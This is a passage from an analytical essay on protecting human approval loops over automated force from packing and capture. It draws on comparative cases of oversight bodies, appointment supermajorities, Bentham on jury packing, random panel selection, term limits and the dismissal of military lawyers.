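The Dutch board refuses requests about 25 times as often as the British commissioners, but this doesn't show that it is 25 times as strict, because a Dutch permission usually lasts three months and a British interception warrant six. A year-long operation would produce about four Dutch decisions and two British ones, so a single refusal would be 25% of the Dutch decisions or 50% of the British ones.

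The two countries also give advice at different stages. According to IPCO, British commissioners and their staff may offer a non-binding view on an unusual application before the agency submits it. The agency can then drop or fix a weak request before it enters the figures. The Dutch figures include refusals for missing information that a British commissioner might have resolved by asking a question. In both countries ministers see the requests first, so a minister who rejects weak ones leaves the reviewers with fewer to refuse, which makes them look lenient.

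IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner's 2023 Annual Report* attributes the office's few refusals to rigorous commissioners and careful preparation by the agencies. That could be right, but, as with the US surveillance court, compliant reviewers would produce the same figures.

| Body | Who chooses its members | What the opposition gets | Can it stop a request? |
|---|---|---|---|
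| Dutch parliamentary committee | Party groups, by choosing their leaders | Its own seats | No |
| German control panel | Majority of all Bundestag members | A right to nominate | No |
| German control council | The panel, from senior federal judges | A vote only if it has a seat on the panel | Yes |
| Dutch review board | Lower house nominates, government appoints | A vote in the house | Yes |
| British Judicial Commissioners | Prime minister, on joint recommendation | Nothing | Yes |
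| South African Inspector-General | Two thirds of the National Assembly, then the president | A block, if it has over a third of the seats | No |

### A supermajority that worked

South Africa's Inspector-General of Intelligence monitors the country's civilian, military and police intelligence services. A parliamentary committee recommends a candidate, at least two thirds of the National Assembly must approve, and the president appoints the candidate, according to SAnews' *National Assembly approves Fazel for Inspector-General of Intelligence* (2022).

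In 2022 the ruling African National Congress (ANC) used its majority on the committee to recommend Frank Chikane, an anti-apartheid campaigner who had run President Thabo Mbeki's office. Daily Maverick criticised the party for not winning opposition support first. In June Chikane fell 35 votes short of the required 267. Opposition parties objected to his age and his closeness to the ANC, according to Corruption Watch's *New inspector general of intelligence almost a done deal* (2022).

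The committee then recommended Imtiaz Fazel, who was not the ANC's first choice. BusinessLIVE's *Imtiaz Fazel appointed inspector-general of intelligence* (2022) reports that 83.5% of the Assembly's members endorsed him in September. The rule had stopped the ANC from appointing its preferred candidate, but it had also left the post vacant for seven months.

However, it produced an insider. Fazel had been chief operating officer of the inspector-general's office for eight years and had later worked for the head of the State Security Agency, according to Daily Maverick. Parties that can't agree on a critic of the services may settle on someone who knows the services well and brings expertise, but perhaps also sympathy for them. The two-thirds rule also covers only the appointment. The president later suspended Fazel on his own authority during a parliamentary investigation, according to SAnews'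 *President Ramaphosa suspends Inspector-General of Intelligence*.

### When one party has the two thirds

A supermajority rule protects a minority only if no party can reach the threshold alone. In Hungary's 2010 election, Viktor Orbán's Fidesz and its small ally won about 53% of the party-list vote and 263 of 386 seats, or 68%. In 2014 they won about 45% of the vote and 133 of 199 seats, the minimum for a two-thirds majority.

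Hungary's parliament elected Constitutional Court judges by a two-thirds vote, and before 2010 a committee with one member from each parliamentary party nominated them. Fidesz made the committee's seats proportional to the parties' seats in parliament, which let the governing parties nominate judges alone. It then enlarged the court from 11 judges to 15 and, with the two-thirds rule still in force, filled the new seats with its own votes.

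The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, has criticised this use of a supermajority. In its *Joint Opinion on the 2020 Amendments to the Electoral Legislation* on Hungary, it argues that supermajority rules exist to make the government seek agreement with the opposition, and that a coalition defeats this purpose when it doesn't try because it already has the votes.

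The same problem arose in Serbia in 2021, when one party dominated parliament and could easily reach two thirds of the votes. The Venice Commission advised keeping the threshold but adding eligibility rules to distance candidates from party politics (extracts in Venice Commission, 2022). Such rules would keep out party officials, but not loyal lawyers who had never joined a party.

For Georgia's election commission, the Venice Commission suggested a double majority: separate majorities among members of the ruling parties and of the opposition parties. In Hungary after 2014, this would have required the votes of at least 34 of the 66 opposition members. That would have been a real obstacle, but a government could try to get round it by sponsoring a friendly party that counts as opposition, or could repeal the rule. Two thirds of Hungary's parliament can amend the constitution, so no appointment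 rule could have bound Fidesz for long.

### How Spain's parties stalled and traded

If no party can reach the threshold alone, a large minority can block every nominee. The deadlock over Spain's General Council of the Judiciary is an unusually good test of what stalling achieves because it lasted so long, although the council appoints and promotes judges and doesn't approve surveillance or force.

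Spain's judicial council has twenty members, twelve of them judges. At first, judges elected those twelve. The resulting council leaned conservative, and in 1985 the Socialist government gave parliament the power to choose them, so parliament now elects all twenty members by a three-fifths majority (Groppi, *Setting Standards on Judicial Councils*). The Constitutional Court allowed the change in 1986 but warned that parties might divide the seats among themselves by quota.

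The council's mandate expired in 2018, and for more than five years the Socialists and the conservative People's Party could not agree on successors. International IDEA's *Agreement reached to renew judicial service commission, ending five-year stalemate* (2024) reports that the old members stayed in office during that time. The Irish Times (2024) attributes the deadlock to the conservatives' refusal to give up influence to the governing Socialists. The conservatives had good reason to wait, since the old council dated from when they governed and would stay in place until there was a deal.

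In 2021 parliament tried to discourage delay by limiting an expired council to caretaker powers, which barred it from making senior judicial appointments. Many posts went unfilled, but the deadlock lasted another three years. The vacancies hurt the courts and the people waiting for judgments much more than they hurt the party that was stalling.

The European Commission (2024) helped end the deadlock by leading talks between the two parties from January 2024, and they reached a deal on 25 June. Each party chose ten of the twenty members, and the new council would need at least twelve votes to choose its president, according to The Corner's *Government and opposition reach agreement on renewal of General Council*. ElNacional.cat reports that the parties also promised not to support any amendment to the accompanying reform unless both had signed it, which left smaller parties no room to change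 the reform. The deal was close to the sharing of seats that the Constitutional Court had warned about in 1986.

Parties can also trade across institutions, and one may accept a poor candidate for one body in return for an ally on another. Carreno and Landauro reported for Reuters that an earlier package between the same two parties settled seats on the Constitutional Court together with top jobs at the ombudsman's office, the audit court and the data protection agency.

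Trading seats is less harmful in an approval loop than it sounds. If every member must consent and two rival parties each fill half the seats, either party's appointees can stop the other from misusing the force. This protection fails when both parties want the same thing, such as using police robots against a movement they both oppose. The people most at risk would then be supporters of parties too small to join the deal.

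The new council drew up two proposals for choosing its judicial members. One would have judges elect them directly, while the other would have judges preselect candidates and parliament make the final choice. In October 2025 the Venice Commission backed direct election. Groppi reports that it objected to a final political choice, even by supermajority, but warned that judges' associations could act as proxies for parties.

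### Who gains from each remedy

A party will stall if it expects to do better without an agreement than with one. The Venice Commission therefore recommends a fallback that is "unattractive both to the majority and the minority", so that both prefer to negotiate. Few of the usual remedies for deadlock are unattractive to both sides.

| What happens without an agreement | Who gains by stalling |
|---|---|
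| The old members stay | The party that prefers them |
| The required majority falls in later rounds | The governing party |
| Another official fills the seats | The party closer to that official |
| The top candidate on a ranked list gets the seat | The party that prefers that candidate |
| The other chamber elects | The party that is stronger there |
| The seats stay empty | Whoever benefits from a smaller or paralysed body |

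Supermajority rules are easiest to exploit when the required majority falls after failed votes. Georgia's rules for electing its election commission required two thirds in the first two rounds, three fifths in the third and a simple majority in the fourth, with at least four weeks between rounds. The Venice Commission's *Urgent Joint Opinion Revised Draft Amendments to the Election Code* called the new provisions a positive step. But a governing party that wanted its own candidate could wait twelve weeks for the simple-majority round. The Commission later warned that a simple-majority fallback could let the ruling party elect members alone.

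The Venice Commission has sometimes accepted a simple-majority fallback anyway. According to Moldpres' *Venice Commission completing procedure for appointing international members of evaluation commissions*, it thought the urgency of the reform justified one for appointing foreign members of Moldova's temporary commissions for vetting judges and prosecutors, but it wanted enough time between the votes. The parties could use that time to negotiate, but the majority would have little reason to compromise if it could win the later vote alone.

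If someone else fills a seat when parliament can't agree, the body's independence depends on that person. In 2020 the Venice Commission suggested that Bulgaria might let the president or the ombudsman temporarily fill some seats on its judicial councils. A party allied with the president would then have little reason to compromise. In Albania, parliament chooses some Constitutional Court judges from a ranked list by a three-fifths vote, and the top candidate gets the seat if parliament fails to choose (Venice Commission, 2020). A party that likes the top candidate can wait, so the outcome depends on whether the people who rank the candidates are independent.

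Germany amended its constitution in December 2024 to protect the Constitutional Court. The Bundestag and the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, each elect half of the court's sixteen judges. The amendment wrote the number of judges and their single twelve-year terms into the constitution. It also combined two remedies for delayed appointments: judges stay in office until their successors take over, and ordinary law may let the other chamber choose if one fails to elect a judge in time. A party that can block a candidate in the Bundestag therefore gains little by stalling if it is weak in the state governments, but might gain a lot if it is strong there.

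The amendment left the two-thirds requirement for electing judges in ordinary law, so a simple majority can abolish it. Putting it in the constitution would have protected the opposition's influence, but also any future minority's power to block candidates. The choice mattered soon after the 2025 election, when the governing parties, the Greens and the one member for the Danish minority's party together had 414 seats, six short of two thirds. But the first serious delay came from inside the government. In July 2025 the Bundestag called off a vote on three judges because many conservatives would not support a candidate whom their coalition partner had nominated. It filled the seats only in September, after she had withdrawn.

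Proportional voting avoids most of this. Each party fills seats according to its strength, so the parties don't have to agree on nominees and none gains by stalling. But if the body decides by majority, the government's appointees would still win, so the method protects a minority well only in a loop where every approver, or nearly every one, must consent.

An approval loop over automated force also needs a rule for empty seats. If two of five joint approvers leave and the rule ignores their empty seats, the 67% chance of a block drops to 49%, so a ruler can weaken the veto by failing to agree on successors. If each vacancy counts as a refusal, the ruler can't use the force at all, but a minority could then disarm the country by blocking appointments. Letting the old approvers stay for a fixed period, perhaps six months, would prevent both problems during that time. After that, the seats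 would have to go to people neither side could choose.

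## Can fixed terms, rotation and random selection prevent packing?

A lottery can fill a seat with someone neither side chose, which avoids the deadlocks and trades of parliamentary votes. But someone still has to decide who is entered in the lottery. English courts once let an official pick the candidates for juries that tried the government's critics, and the philosopher Jeremy Bentham explained how this gave the official control over the verdict.

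### The guinea corps

Bentham's *The Elements of the Art of Packing, as Applied to Special Juries*, written around 1809 and published in London in 1821 without his involvement, describes the special juries that either side could request instead of an ordinary one. An officer who depended on the chief judge picked 48 names from a list of about 400 men in Middlesex. Each side could strike out twelve, and the jury was made up of the first twelve of the remaining 24, in list order, who turned up. The right to strike names protected nobody because the officer had chosen all 48.

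Special jurors earned a guinea for each case, and some heard several cases in a day. The regulars, known as the "Guinea corps", wanted to keep their places. The officer might never again call a juror who joined in an unwelcome verdict, so nobody had to give jurors orders or dismiss them.

Bentham distinguishes two ways to pack a jury. An official can search for compliant people before each trial, which Bentham compares to hunting wood pigeons. Or he can keep a paid group whose members fear losing their places, which is more like keeping a dovecote. With the second method, a ruler doesn't need to know in advance who is loyal, because he can drop anyone who turns out not to be.

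Bentham was campaigning, and he inferred part of his case. The chief judge of the Exchequer court openly defended using the same jurors repeatedly, but Bentham could only argue that the King's Bench, which tried libels, could borrow them. John Horne Tooke, a radical prosecuted for libel in 1777, gave a more concrete account, which an MP read to the House of Commons in 1823. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, Tooke watched the officer choose the jurors for his trial. When an unwelcome name came up, the sheriff's man would say that the person was dead. He said this of a tobacconist who sold Tooke his snuff, but Tooke had read that day that the City of London had just put the tobacconist on a committee. The officer let the name stand, but the government's solicitor then struck it out.

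In the 1823 debate, several members argued that even if the present officer was honest, his successor might not be, and some wanted a ballot. One added that somebody should also check which names went into the box. The Attorney General defended the system and challenged members to name a case in which the Crown had improperly influenced the choice.

Home Secretary Robert Peel's 1825 jury reform changed both how jurors were drawn and how the list of eligible men was compiled. Hansard records his plan to give every eligible man a number and have an officer draw 48 numbered cards. Peel also took the job of listing eligible men away from parish constables, who would leave a name off for a small payment, and he made more men eligible. For one political trial, the whole of Warwickshire had produced only 54 qualified names, so drawing 48 of them would have left almost nothing to chance. By May,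 according to Hansard, the bill made the ballot compulsory in criminal cases and whenever the Crown was a party.

### Drawing a panel by lot

Suppose 100 officials are eligible to approve automated force and 30 of them are loyalists. The chance that a randomly selected panel of three is all loyalists is 30/100 × 29/99 × 28/98, or 2.5%. For a panel of five it is 0.2%. If 70 of the 100 are loyalists, the chance for a panel of three rises to 34%.

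| Loyalists among 100 | Panel of three | Panel of five | Panel of three, 50 draws | Panel of five, 50 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2.5% | 0.2% | 72% | 9% |
| 50 | 12% | 3% | 99.8% | 76% |
| 70 | 34% | 16% | Practically 100% | Practically 100% |

The last two columns show the chance of drawing at least one all-loyalist panel if a ruler can resubmit a refused request to new panels, up to 50 panels in total. Random selection therefore prevents packing only if the ruler can't fill the pool with loyalists and can't draw again after a refusal.

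These figures hold only if everyone who isn't a loyalist refuses an unlawful order. If the other 70 officials refuse only 20% of the time, a panel of three drawn from the pool blocks the order 36% of the time, compared with 49% if there were no loyalists. A ruler who could redraw the panel would then have a better than 99% chance of getting consent within five panels. Drawing lots stops a ruler from choosing the most compliant officials, but it doesn't make anyone more willing to refuse.

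Protecting the pool means controlling who leaves it as well as who enters. If the ruler finds reasons to exclude 35 of the 70 other officials, the chance of drawing three loyalists rises from 2.5% to 9%, even though he hasn't added anyone. One defence is to include everyone who holds a certain rank or qualification and let a body outside the ruler's control decide on exceptions.

Redraws can also take less obvious forms. An official can redraw a seat by declaring the drawn approver ill or dead. A requester can change a few details of a refused request and call it new, or wait for a loyal panel. If a new panel of three takes over every week and he can find out who is on it, 50 weeks give him the same 72% chance of a fully loyal panel as 50 redraws. Bentham wanted officials to draw jurors' names from a dark box immediately before the trial, so that neither side knew the jurors in advance. Approvers'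 names would likewise have to stay secret until the request reached them, and a refusal would have to bind later panels unless the facts had changed.

### Poland's judge lottery

Poland's Ministry of Justice has used a computer system called SLPS to assign cases to judges at random since January 2018. The media reported that the system had repeatedly assigned one person's politically sensitive trials to the same judge, according to Moje Państwo Foundation's *Algorithm of the System of Random Allocation of Cases finally disclosed!* (2021). This alone is weak evidence of manipulation, because in a court with ten judges, random assignment would give a defendant with three cases the same judge at least twice 28% of the time. But outsiders couldn't check whether chance was the explanation, and the foundation litigated for four years before it won access to the algorithm. Poland's Supreme Audit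 Office also found that the system had not achieved random and even allocation by the end of the audit, according to DELab UW's *Random Case Allocation System Algorithm as public information*. The auditors blamed missing functions and other defects rather than rigging.

A Warsaw court later asked the EU's Court of Justice whether a judge whom SLPS had assigned could form a lawful tribunal. The Warsaw court complained in its questions, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, that the source code was still secret and that nobody could check how easily the system could be manipulated. The case began when a court's governing college released a judge from her cases and the system drew a replacement. EU Law Radar's *Case C-159/25, Rowicz* points out that a random draw can make an improper removal look innocent, because the interference happens before the draw.

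The Court of Justice ruled on 15 October 2026 that a bench could be independent after such a redraw where the first judge had asked to be released. *System Losowego Przydziału Spraw nie jest idealny* (2026), an article in the Polish daily Rzeczpospolita, says the system should run on transparent rules that exclude arbitrary use and unauthorised interference. Peel's numbered cards met that standard more easily than secret software does, because anyone in the room could compare them with the list.

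Poland's government had meanwhile made the selection of judges less random. In September 2025 Justice Minister Waldemar Żurek signed an ordinance that let court heads, whom the ministry selects, choose two of the three judges on a panel, according to Brussels Signal's *Polish Government ends random selection of judges for court cases* (2025). Żurek replied that the system would still draw the lead judge and that a department head would pick the other two under a clear procedure. He also said that under the old system one person at the ministry could decide which judge got which case, according to 300Polityka's *Żurek* (2025).

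If Żurek was right about the old system, it disguised a choice as chance, which made it worse in that respect than open selection. But choosing two of three members is enough to control a panel that decides by majority. If all three must approve, the member drawn at random can still veto. With 30 loyalists among 100 officials, a ruler who picks two members and leaves the third to the draw gets a fully loyal panel 30% of the time, compared with 2.5% when all three are drawn.

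In October 2026, Poland's Supreme Court removed 35 judges from a case about challenges to the status of its "new judges", whose appointments are disputed. That left new judges to decide the case, according to Rzeczpospolita's *"Hucpa i czeski film" w Sądzie Najwyższym* (2026). The older judges may also have had a stake in the answer, but once only new judges remained, no method of drawing a panel could have restored the balance.

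### How long staggered terms delay a ruler

Some approvers need to serve long enough to learn the job, so a legislature may prefer fixed terms to drawing new approvers at random for each request. If the terms are staggered, a new ruler has to wait for each seat to fall vacant. Suppose a loop has nine seats with nine-year terms, one term ends each year, and a new ruler appoints only loyalists. Loyalists would hold five seats, a majority, in his fifth year.

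How much time this buys depends on how many approvers must consent. The table assumes that nobody leaves early.

| Who must consent | Nine-year terms, one seat a year | Three-year terms, three seats a year |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of nine | First year | First year |
| A majority | Fifth year | Second year |
| All nine | Ninth year | Third year |

Staggered terms work best with joint approval. A ruler limited to eight years in office could never fill all nine seats, so at least one approver would always owe the post to someone else. That helps only if the predecessor wasn't an ally and the ruler can't dismiss approvers early. When one consent is enough, staggering offers no real protection, because the ruler needs only a single appointment.

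Resignations can upset the schedule. If every replacement gets a full nine-year term, a loyalist with one year left could resign just before the ruler leaves office, and the ruler could then fill the seat for another nine years. Letting replacements serve only the rest of the original term removes that advantage.

### One term or several

An approver who wants another term has a reason to please whoever grants it. Suppose an order needs the approval of all five approvers, and each would independently refuse an unlawful one 20% of the time, but only 10% of the time if they hoped for reappointment. That hope would cut the chance that they block the order from 67% to 41%, even if the ruler chose none of them.

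The European Court of Human Rights offers unusually good evidence on fixed terms. Each member state has one judge on the court, who sits in cases involving that state. In 2010 a treaty change called Protocol 14 replaced renewable six-year terms with single nine-year terms. The judges then became less likely to favour the states that had nominated them. Because the change also applied to judges already on the court, this difference doesn't just reflect states choosing different people. In a concurring opinion reposted by Lexploria, a judge wrote that practical experience had prompted the change and that the problem went well beyond the newer member states.

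Stiansen, in *Institutional Reform and Judicial Behaviour in the European Court of Human Rights*, notes that governments can still reward loyal judges with other posts when their terms end. An approver with a single term may likewise hope for an ambassadorship or a seat on a defence company's board. Banning approvers from such jobs for a few years after they leave would help, but it would also put off some good candidates. A pension would make a later job less important to approvers.

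Some researchers doubt that renewable terms do much harm. Hermansen and Naurin studied reappointments to the EU's Court of Justice in *Shaping the Bench* (2026) and found that governments considered judges' ideology and their influence on the court. They suggest that governments rely partly on colleagues' assessments of a judge, so the prospect of reappointment may encourage good work as well as obedience. But they also found that secret voting didn't protect judges from losing their posts over ideology. This is a reason to avoid reappointment in an approval loop, since a ruler might infer an approver's views even if individual votes were secret.

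### Rotation by calendar or by choice

Calendar rotation moves every approver on a set date, regardless of what they have approved or refused. Bentham thought constant change protected early juries, because no juror served long enough for the judge to win him over. With a permanent jury, a friendly look from the judge to a leading juror he knew could settle the verdict. Regular moves would likewise keep approvers from growing close to the commander whose requests they judge.

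A predictable rota can make bribery easier. Bentham gives the example of a county that calls its 480 jurors in alphabetical order, 48 at a time, so that anyone planning a bribe can work out whom to approach next. An approval loop could avoid this by changing approvers on fixed dates but drawing the new ones by lot. If the ruler appoints them instead, frequent rotation gives him more appointments and lets him pack the loop faster.

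Rotation at a superior's discretion is much more dangerous, because the superior can transfer the people who refuse. Suppose that 20% of officials would always refuse an unlawful order and the rest never would. A superior starts with five officials chosen at random and replaces each one who refuses with another random official. On average, the superior needs just over one transfer to get a panel that always consents, which would look like ordinary staff turnover to an outsider.

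In two rulings from September 2026, Polish courts accepted powers to reassign judges. The Constitutional Tribunal held that moving Supreme Court judges between chambers is constitutional, according to Rzeczpospolita's *TK uderza w TSUE. Europejski Trybunał nie może oceniać statusu polskich sędziów* (2026). A week later, the Supreme Court said that a bench isn't defective merely because the justice minister seconded one of its judges from a lower court, as Rzeczpospolita's *Sąd Najwyższy odmówił uchwały, ale wyjaśnił, co z delegowanymi sędziami* (2026) reports. Neither ruling shows that anyone moved a judge to change a verdict. Courts need to cover absences and heavy workloads, but a minister who can grant a desirable posting can use it to reward a cooperative judge. Requiring transfers to wait until the next fixed date would make it harder to punish a judge who refuses to cooperate.

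The evidence is stronger for ending reappointment than for rotation. The change at the European Court of Human Rights affected judges' terms, not how often they moved, so it can't show whether officials who rotate on a fixed schedule refuse more unlawful requests.

### Expertise, continuity and secrecy

The chief judge of the Exchequer defended permanent jurors partly because they gained experience. That argument is stronger for approvers, who may have to read sensor data or spot a weakness in a target list.

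Bentham also wanted some better-educated jurors, but he proposed mixing them with ordinary ones instead of giving them every seat. A loop could similarly draw one approver from a small pool of experts and two from a larger general pool. Suppose 10 of the 20 experts and 20 of the 80 other officials are loyalists. The chance of drawing three loyalists is then 3%, slightly more than the 2.5% from a single pool of 100 with the same 30 loyalists. The difference is small because the expert pool, though easier to pack, fills only one of the three seats. Bentham also wanted the two groups to come from different districts, so that the richer jurors couldn't intimidate neighbours who depended on them. In a military loop, this would mean never drawing an expert's subordinates to serve alongside him.

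New panels also lose continuity, so they may not recognise a strike request that an earlier panel refused a few days before. Written reasons and a shared record would help, as long as the requester can't edit the record. Overlapping terms would also keep some experienced people in the loop.

A large pool makes secrecy harder to preserve, because everyone in it needs to be ready to see classified evidence. If each person has a 1% chance of leaking something in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is 5% for a fixed group of five and 63% for a pool of 100. Showing each request only to the panel on duty would reduce what any one person could reveal. But all 100 would still need security clearances, which a ruler might revoke to shrink the pool.

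## How are approvers removed, replaced or bypassed after appointment?

A lottery or a supermajority vote controls who becomes an approver, but a ruler can still change the approval loop afterwards, for example by revoking approvers' security clearances. Rulers who wanted friendlier courts have found many other ways to do this.

*Comparative court-packing* (Kosař and Šipulová, 2023) sorts cases from around the world into three strategies: adding seats, emptying seats, and swapping the people who hold them. It counts a change as packing only if the change is irregular, someone actively drives it, and it creates a new majority or restricts the old one. A president who fills a dead judge's seat is therefore not packing the court. The cases come from top courts, so the strategies work somewhat differently in a loop where every approver must consent.

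### Which changes defeat which rule

Adding seats is the most common strategy, perhaps because it looks compatible with the rule of law. In 1990 Argentina's president, Carlos Menem, enlarged the Supreme Court from five judges to nine. Argentines came to call the result the "automatic Menemist majority". Hugo Chávez enlarged Venezuela's Supreme Court from 20 judges to 32, in a way that gave him a majority on every panel.

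With four loyalists among nine judges, a president needs only one of the original five to win a vote. Under joint approval, the four loyalists would not help him, because any of the original five could still refuse. The table assumes five original approvers who each independently refuse an unlawful order 20% of the time.

| What the ruler does | All must consent | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% chance of a block | 6% |
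| Adds four loyalists | 67% | 0.03% |
| Dismisses everyone who refuses and ignores the empty seats | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| Replaces everyone who refuses with a loyalist | 0% | 0% |

If a loop requires all five approvers to consent but doesn't count empty seats, a ruler can dismiss anyone who refuses, and the order fails only if all five refuse. This turns joint approval into alternative approval, where one person's consent is enough, without changing the wording of the rule. A loop that requires everyone's consent therefore needs more protection against dismissals than against new seats.

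### China's emptied commission

On 28 August 2026, the standing committee of China's parliament removed Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli from the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, according to AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026). Zhang had been Xi Jinping's deputy on the commission, and Liu its chief of joint staff. The commission used to have seven members, and removing Zhang and Liu left two active ones, including Xi.

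In September the party expelled both generals. Ruberry (2026), in *Xi purges top generals for 'disloyalty'*, reports allegations of disloyalty and corruption, and "unprecedented" charges of forming cliques and factions. The army's newspaper said the two had contributed to problems that undermined the party's "absolute leadership over the military".

The Straits Times' *China’s purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (2026) reports that Chinese and foreign observers disagree about the purge. Tian Shichen, a former defence ministry official who runs a Chinese think tank, said that removing corrupt officers makes the forces more effective, and he dismissed the idea that Xi had concentrated personal power. James Char, a security scholar in Singapore, thought the purge had strengthened Xi's position. Both could be partly right, since a corrupt general can also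 be a rival, but outsiders have no way to test the charges.

China's constitution gives the commission's chairman overall responsibility for its work, so the members had no formal veto over Xi, though they could still argue with him or stall. Char doesn't expect the five empty seats to be filled before the party congress in late 2027. Xi has little reason to fill them sooner if the vacancies don't stop the commission from acting. Dozens of second-line officers have taken over key posts, and routine operations continue. But Ruby Osman, an analyst at the Tony Blair Institute in London, expects the upheaval to cause trouble in more complex operations, such as a full-scale attack on Taiwan.

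### The general who told his superiors to dismiss him

On 18 May 1989, the leaders of the Beijing Military Region ordered Major General Xu Qinxian to send 15,000 soldiers of his 38th Group Army into the capital, with 200 to 300 armoured vehicles. Xu refused to lead them. Human Rights in China's *Trial Transcript of General Xu Qinxian* (2025) reports that a six-hour video of his secret trial appeared online in November 2025. Small Wars Journal's *Leaked Top Secret PLA Court-Martial* (2025) dates the trial to 17 March 1990.

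The English transcript in Human Rights in China's *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025) gives Xu's reasons for resisting. He had asked what the "other weapons" in the order were and was told heavy machine guns. He told his superiors that the protests were a mass political movement, which the government should resolve mainly by political means, and that soldiers would find good and bad people mixed together in the crowd. He suggested that the party and state leadership meet to discuss the deployment properly, and that the legislature could discuss it too. When a superior said that the order should still go through Xu as commander, Xu replied, "Superiors can appoint me, and they can also dismiss me."

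Xu then telephoned the order to his army's political commissar and said he would not command the operation himself. At the trial he stressed that he had not obstructed the unit, and his lawyer called his conduct "passive non-execution". NTD's *Rare Video Emerges of Chinese General’s Secret Trial for Defying Tiananmen Orders* reports that troops entered Beijing about two weeks later and fired on civilians on 3 and 4 June.

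Xu's refusal applied only to himself. The operation needed a commander, but not Xu in particular, so his superiors could bypass him within hours. If his refusal had also bound whoever took over, his superiors would have had to change his mind or find a lawful way to overturn it.

The prosecutors also treated the publicity as part of the harm. They read out foreign news reports of Xu's refusal and leaflets from Tiananmen Square that called him a "Hero of Democracy". They also cited witnesses who said Xu had objected to the party issuing such an order in its own name, which he denied.

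### Acting officials and dismissed lawyers

An acting official fills a post temporarily, often without the confirmation that a permanent holder would need, but can still keep a permanent official from working. Kosař and Šipulová describe how Julia Przyłębska, the interim president of Poland's Constitutional Tribunal, put her opponent Stanisław Biernat, the vice-president, on forced leave in 2017. Biernat kept his title but could hear no cases for the last months of his term.

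In February 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force. An acting officer already held the Navy's post. Just Security's *The Caribbean Strikes and the Collapse of Legal Oversight*, by two former government lawyers, cites a CNN report that the Army's top lawyer had questioned the legality of some of Trump's policies before being dismissed. CNN also reported that the acting general counsel had sidelined the Army lawyer.

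Hegseth wanted to avoid "roadblocks to orders", according to The Intercept's *Pentagon Official Trump Boat Strike Was a Criminal Attack on Civilians* (2025). A defence secretary has a reasonable case for choosing his own advisers, because somebody answerable to voters should be able to replace a lawyer who invents legal obstacles to a policy those voters chose.

The two former officials reply that federal law forbids anyone in the department to interfere with military lawyers' independent advice. Congress strengthened that protection after officials ignored such lawyers in the "torture memo" debates of the early 2000s. Hegseth's phrase also doesn't distinguish lawful orders from unlawful ones, and a lawyer is supposed to be a roadblock to unlawful ones. These lawyers only advise, so their dismissal didn't remove a veto, but a commander who never hears that an order may be illegal has less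 reason to refuse it.

### How the boat strikes got past an objection

Since September 2025, American forces have attacked boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific that the administration says carry drugs. By mid-2026, the strikes had killed more than 200 people, according to the International Bar Association's *US presidency*. *US kills 6 in alleged drug boat strike as legal concerns persist* (Ceder, 2026) reports another six deaths on 30 November 2026.

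The senior lawyer at Southern Command, the regional military headquarters, reportedly objected in August 2025, before the first strike. The Independent's *Top military lawyer raised concerns about Trump’s ‘drug boat’ strikes*, citing NBC, says he warned that the strikes could amount to extrajudicial killings and expose service members to legal risk. Such operations usually follow the senior lawyer's opinion, but higher officials can overrule it.

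The Pentagon "categorically denies" that any of its lawyers with knowledge of the operations raised concerns with attorneys in the chain of command about "the strikes conducted thus far". Read narrowly, that denial could be compatible with NBC's report, since the strikes had not yet begun in August. But an anonymous official told The Washington Post that no Pentagon lawyer had dissented from the proposed strikes, which directly contradicts the report.

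Other lawyers reviewed the strikes. Just Security's *Professional Responsibility and the Boat Strikes* cites the Post's account of a "restricted" panel of eight lawyers from several agencies, and of government lawyers who lost their posts after raising concerns. According to The Intercept (2025), Admiral Frank Bradley took advice on the first strike from the lawyer at his own special operations command, a different office from Southern Command's. A small panel can be a sensible way to keep an operation secret, but it also lets whoever picks the panel avoid the office most likely to object.

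A higher legal opinion, from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, then settled the matter inside the government. The administration had requested it in July 2025, and it reportedly found that troops would not face prosecution, according to the Washington Examiner's *DOJ memo says US troops safe from prosecution over smuggling boat strikes*. A February 2025 executive order had made the legal views of the president and the attorney general controlling for everyone in the executive branch, so Southern Command's lawyer could disagree but could not decide the matter.

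Such an opinion also makes commanders less likely to refuse an unlawful order, because its promise of immunity weakens the fear of prosecution, one of the few personal reasons to refuse. A writer in Just Security points out that a future Justice Department need not honour that promise, but the commander has to decide before knowing whether it will.

The legal opinion on the boat strikes was still secret in November 2026. A senator who had read it said it was "broad enough to authorize just about anything", according to the ACLU's *FOIA Case Seeking the Trump Administration’s Legal Justification for Deadly Boat Strikes*. In a court letter, the ACLU (2026) argues that the government has adopted the opinion as the working law for the whole campaign. If so, a single decision about legality has replaced a new decision before each strike.

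Human Rights Watch's *New Questions on September US Boat Strike* (2026) links the US boat strikes to the earlier removal and demotion of senior military lawyers. The link is plausible, but nobody has shown that the dismissed lawyers would have stopped the strikes. If NBC's account is right, the lawyer closest to the operation was still in his post and objected, but the strikes went ahead, so protecting his job would not have been enough without a rule making his objection binding.

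### What "for cause" protected

Legislatures often protect officials by allowing their dismissal only "for cause". In American law, cause usually means "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office" and does not include disagreeing with the president.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews American counter-terrorism programmes, had weaker protection. Its members serve six-year terms, but its statute doesn't say that the president needs a reason to dismiss them. In January 2025 Trump removed its three Democratic members. One of the five seats was already vacant, so the board was left with one member, two short of the three it needs for a quorum.

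A ruler who dismissed so many members of an approval loop that it lost its quorum would lose the use of the force, because the loop could no longer approve anything. Leaving a watchdog without a quorum, by contrast, suits a government that dislikes scrutiny, since the watchdog can't then issue formal findings.

For-cause protection mostly ended on 29 June 2026, when the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the Federal Trade Commission's for-cause clause was unconstitutional. Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic commissioner, despite the clause. The Court also overruled a 1935 decision that had upheld the same protection. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that members of dozens of similar bodies now probably serve at the president's pleasure.

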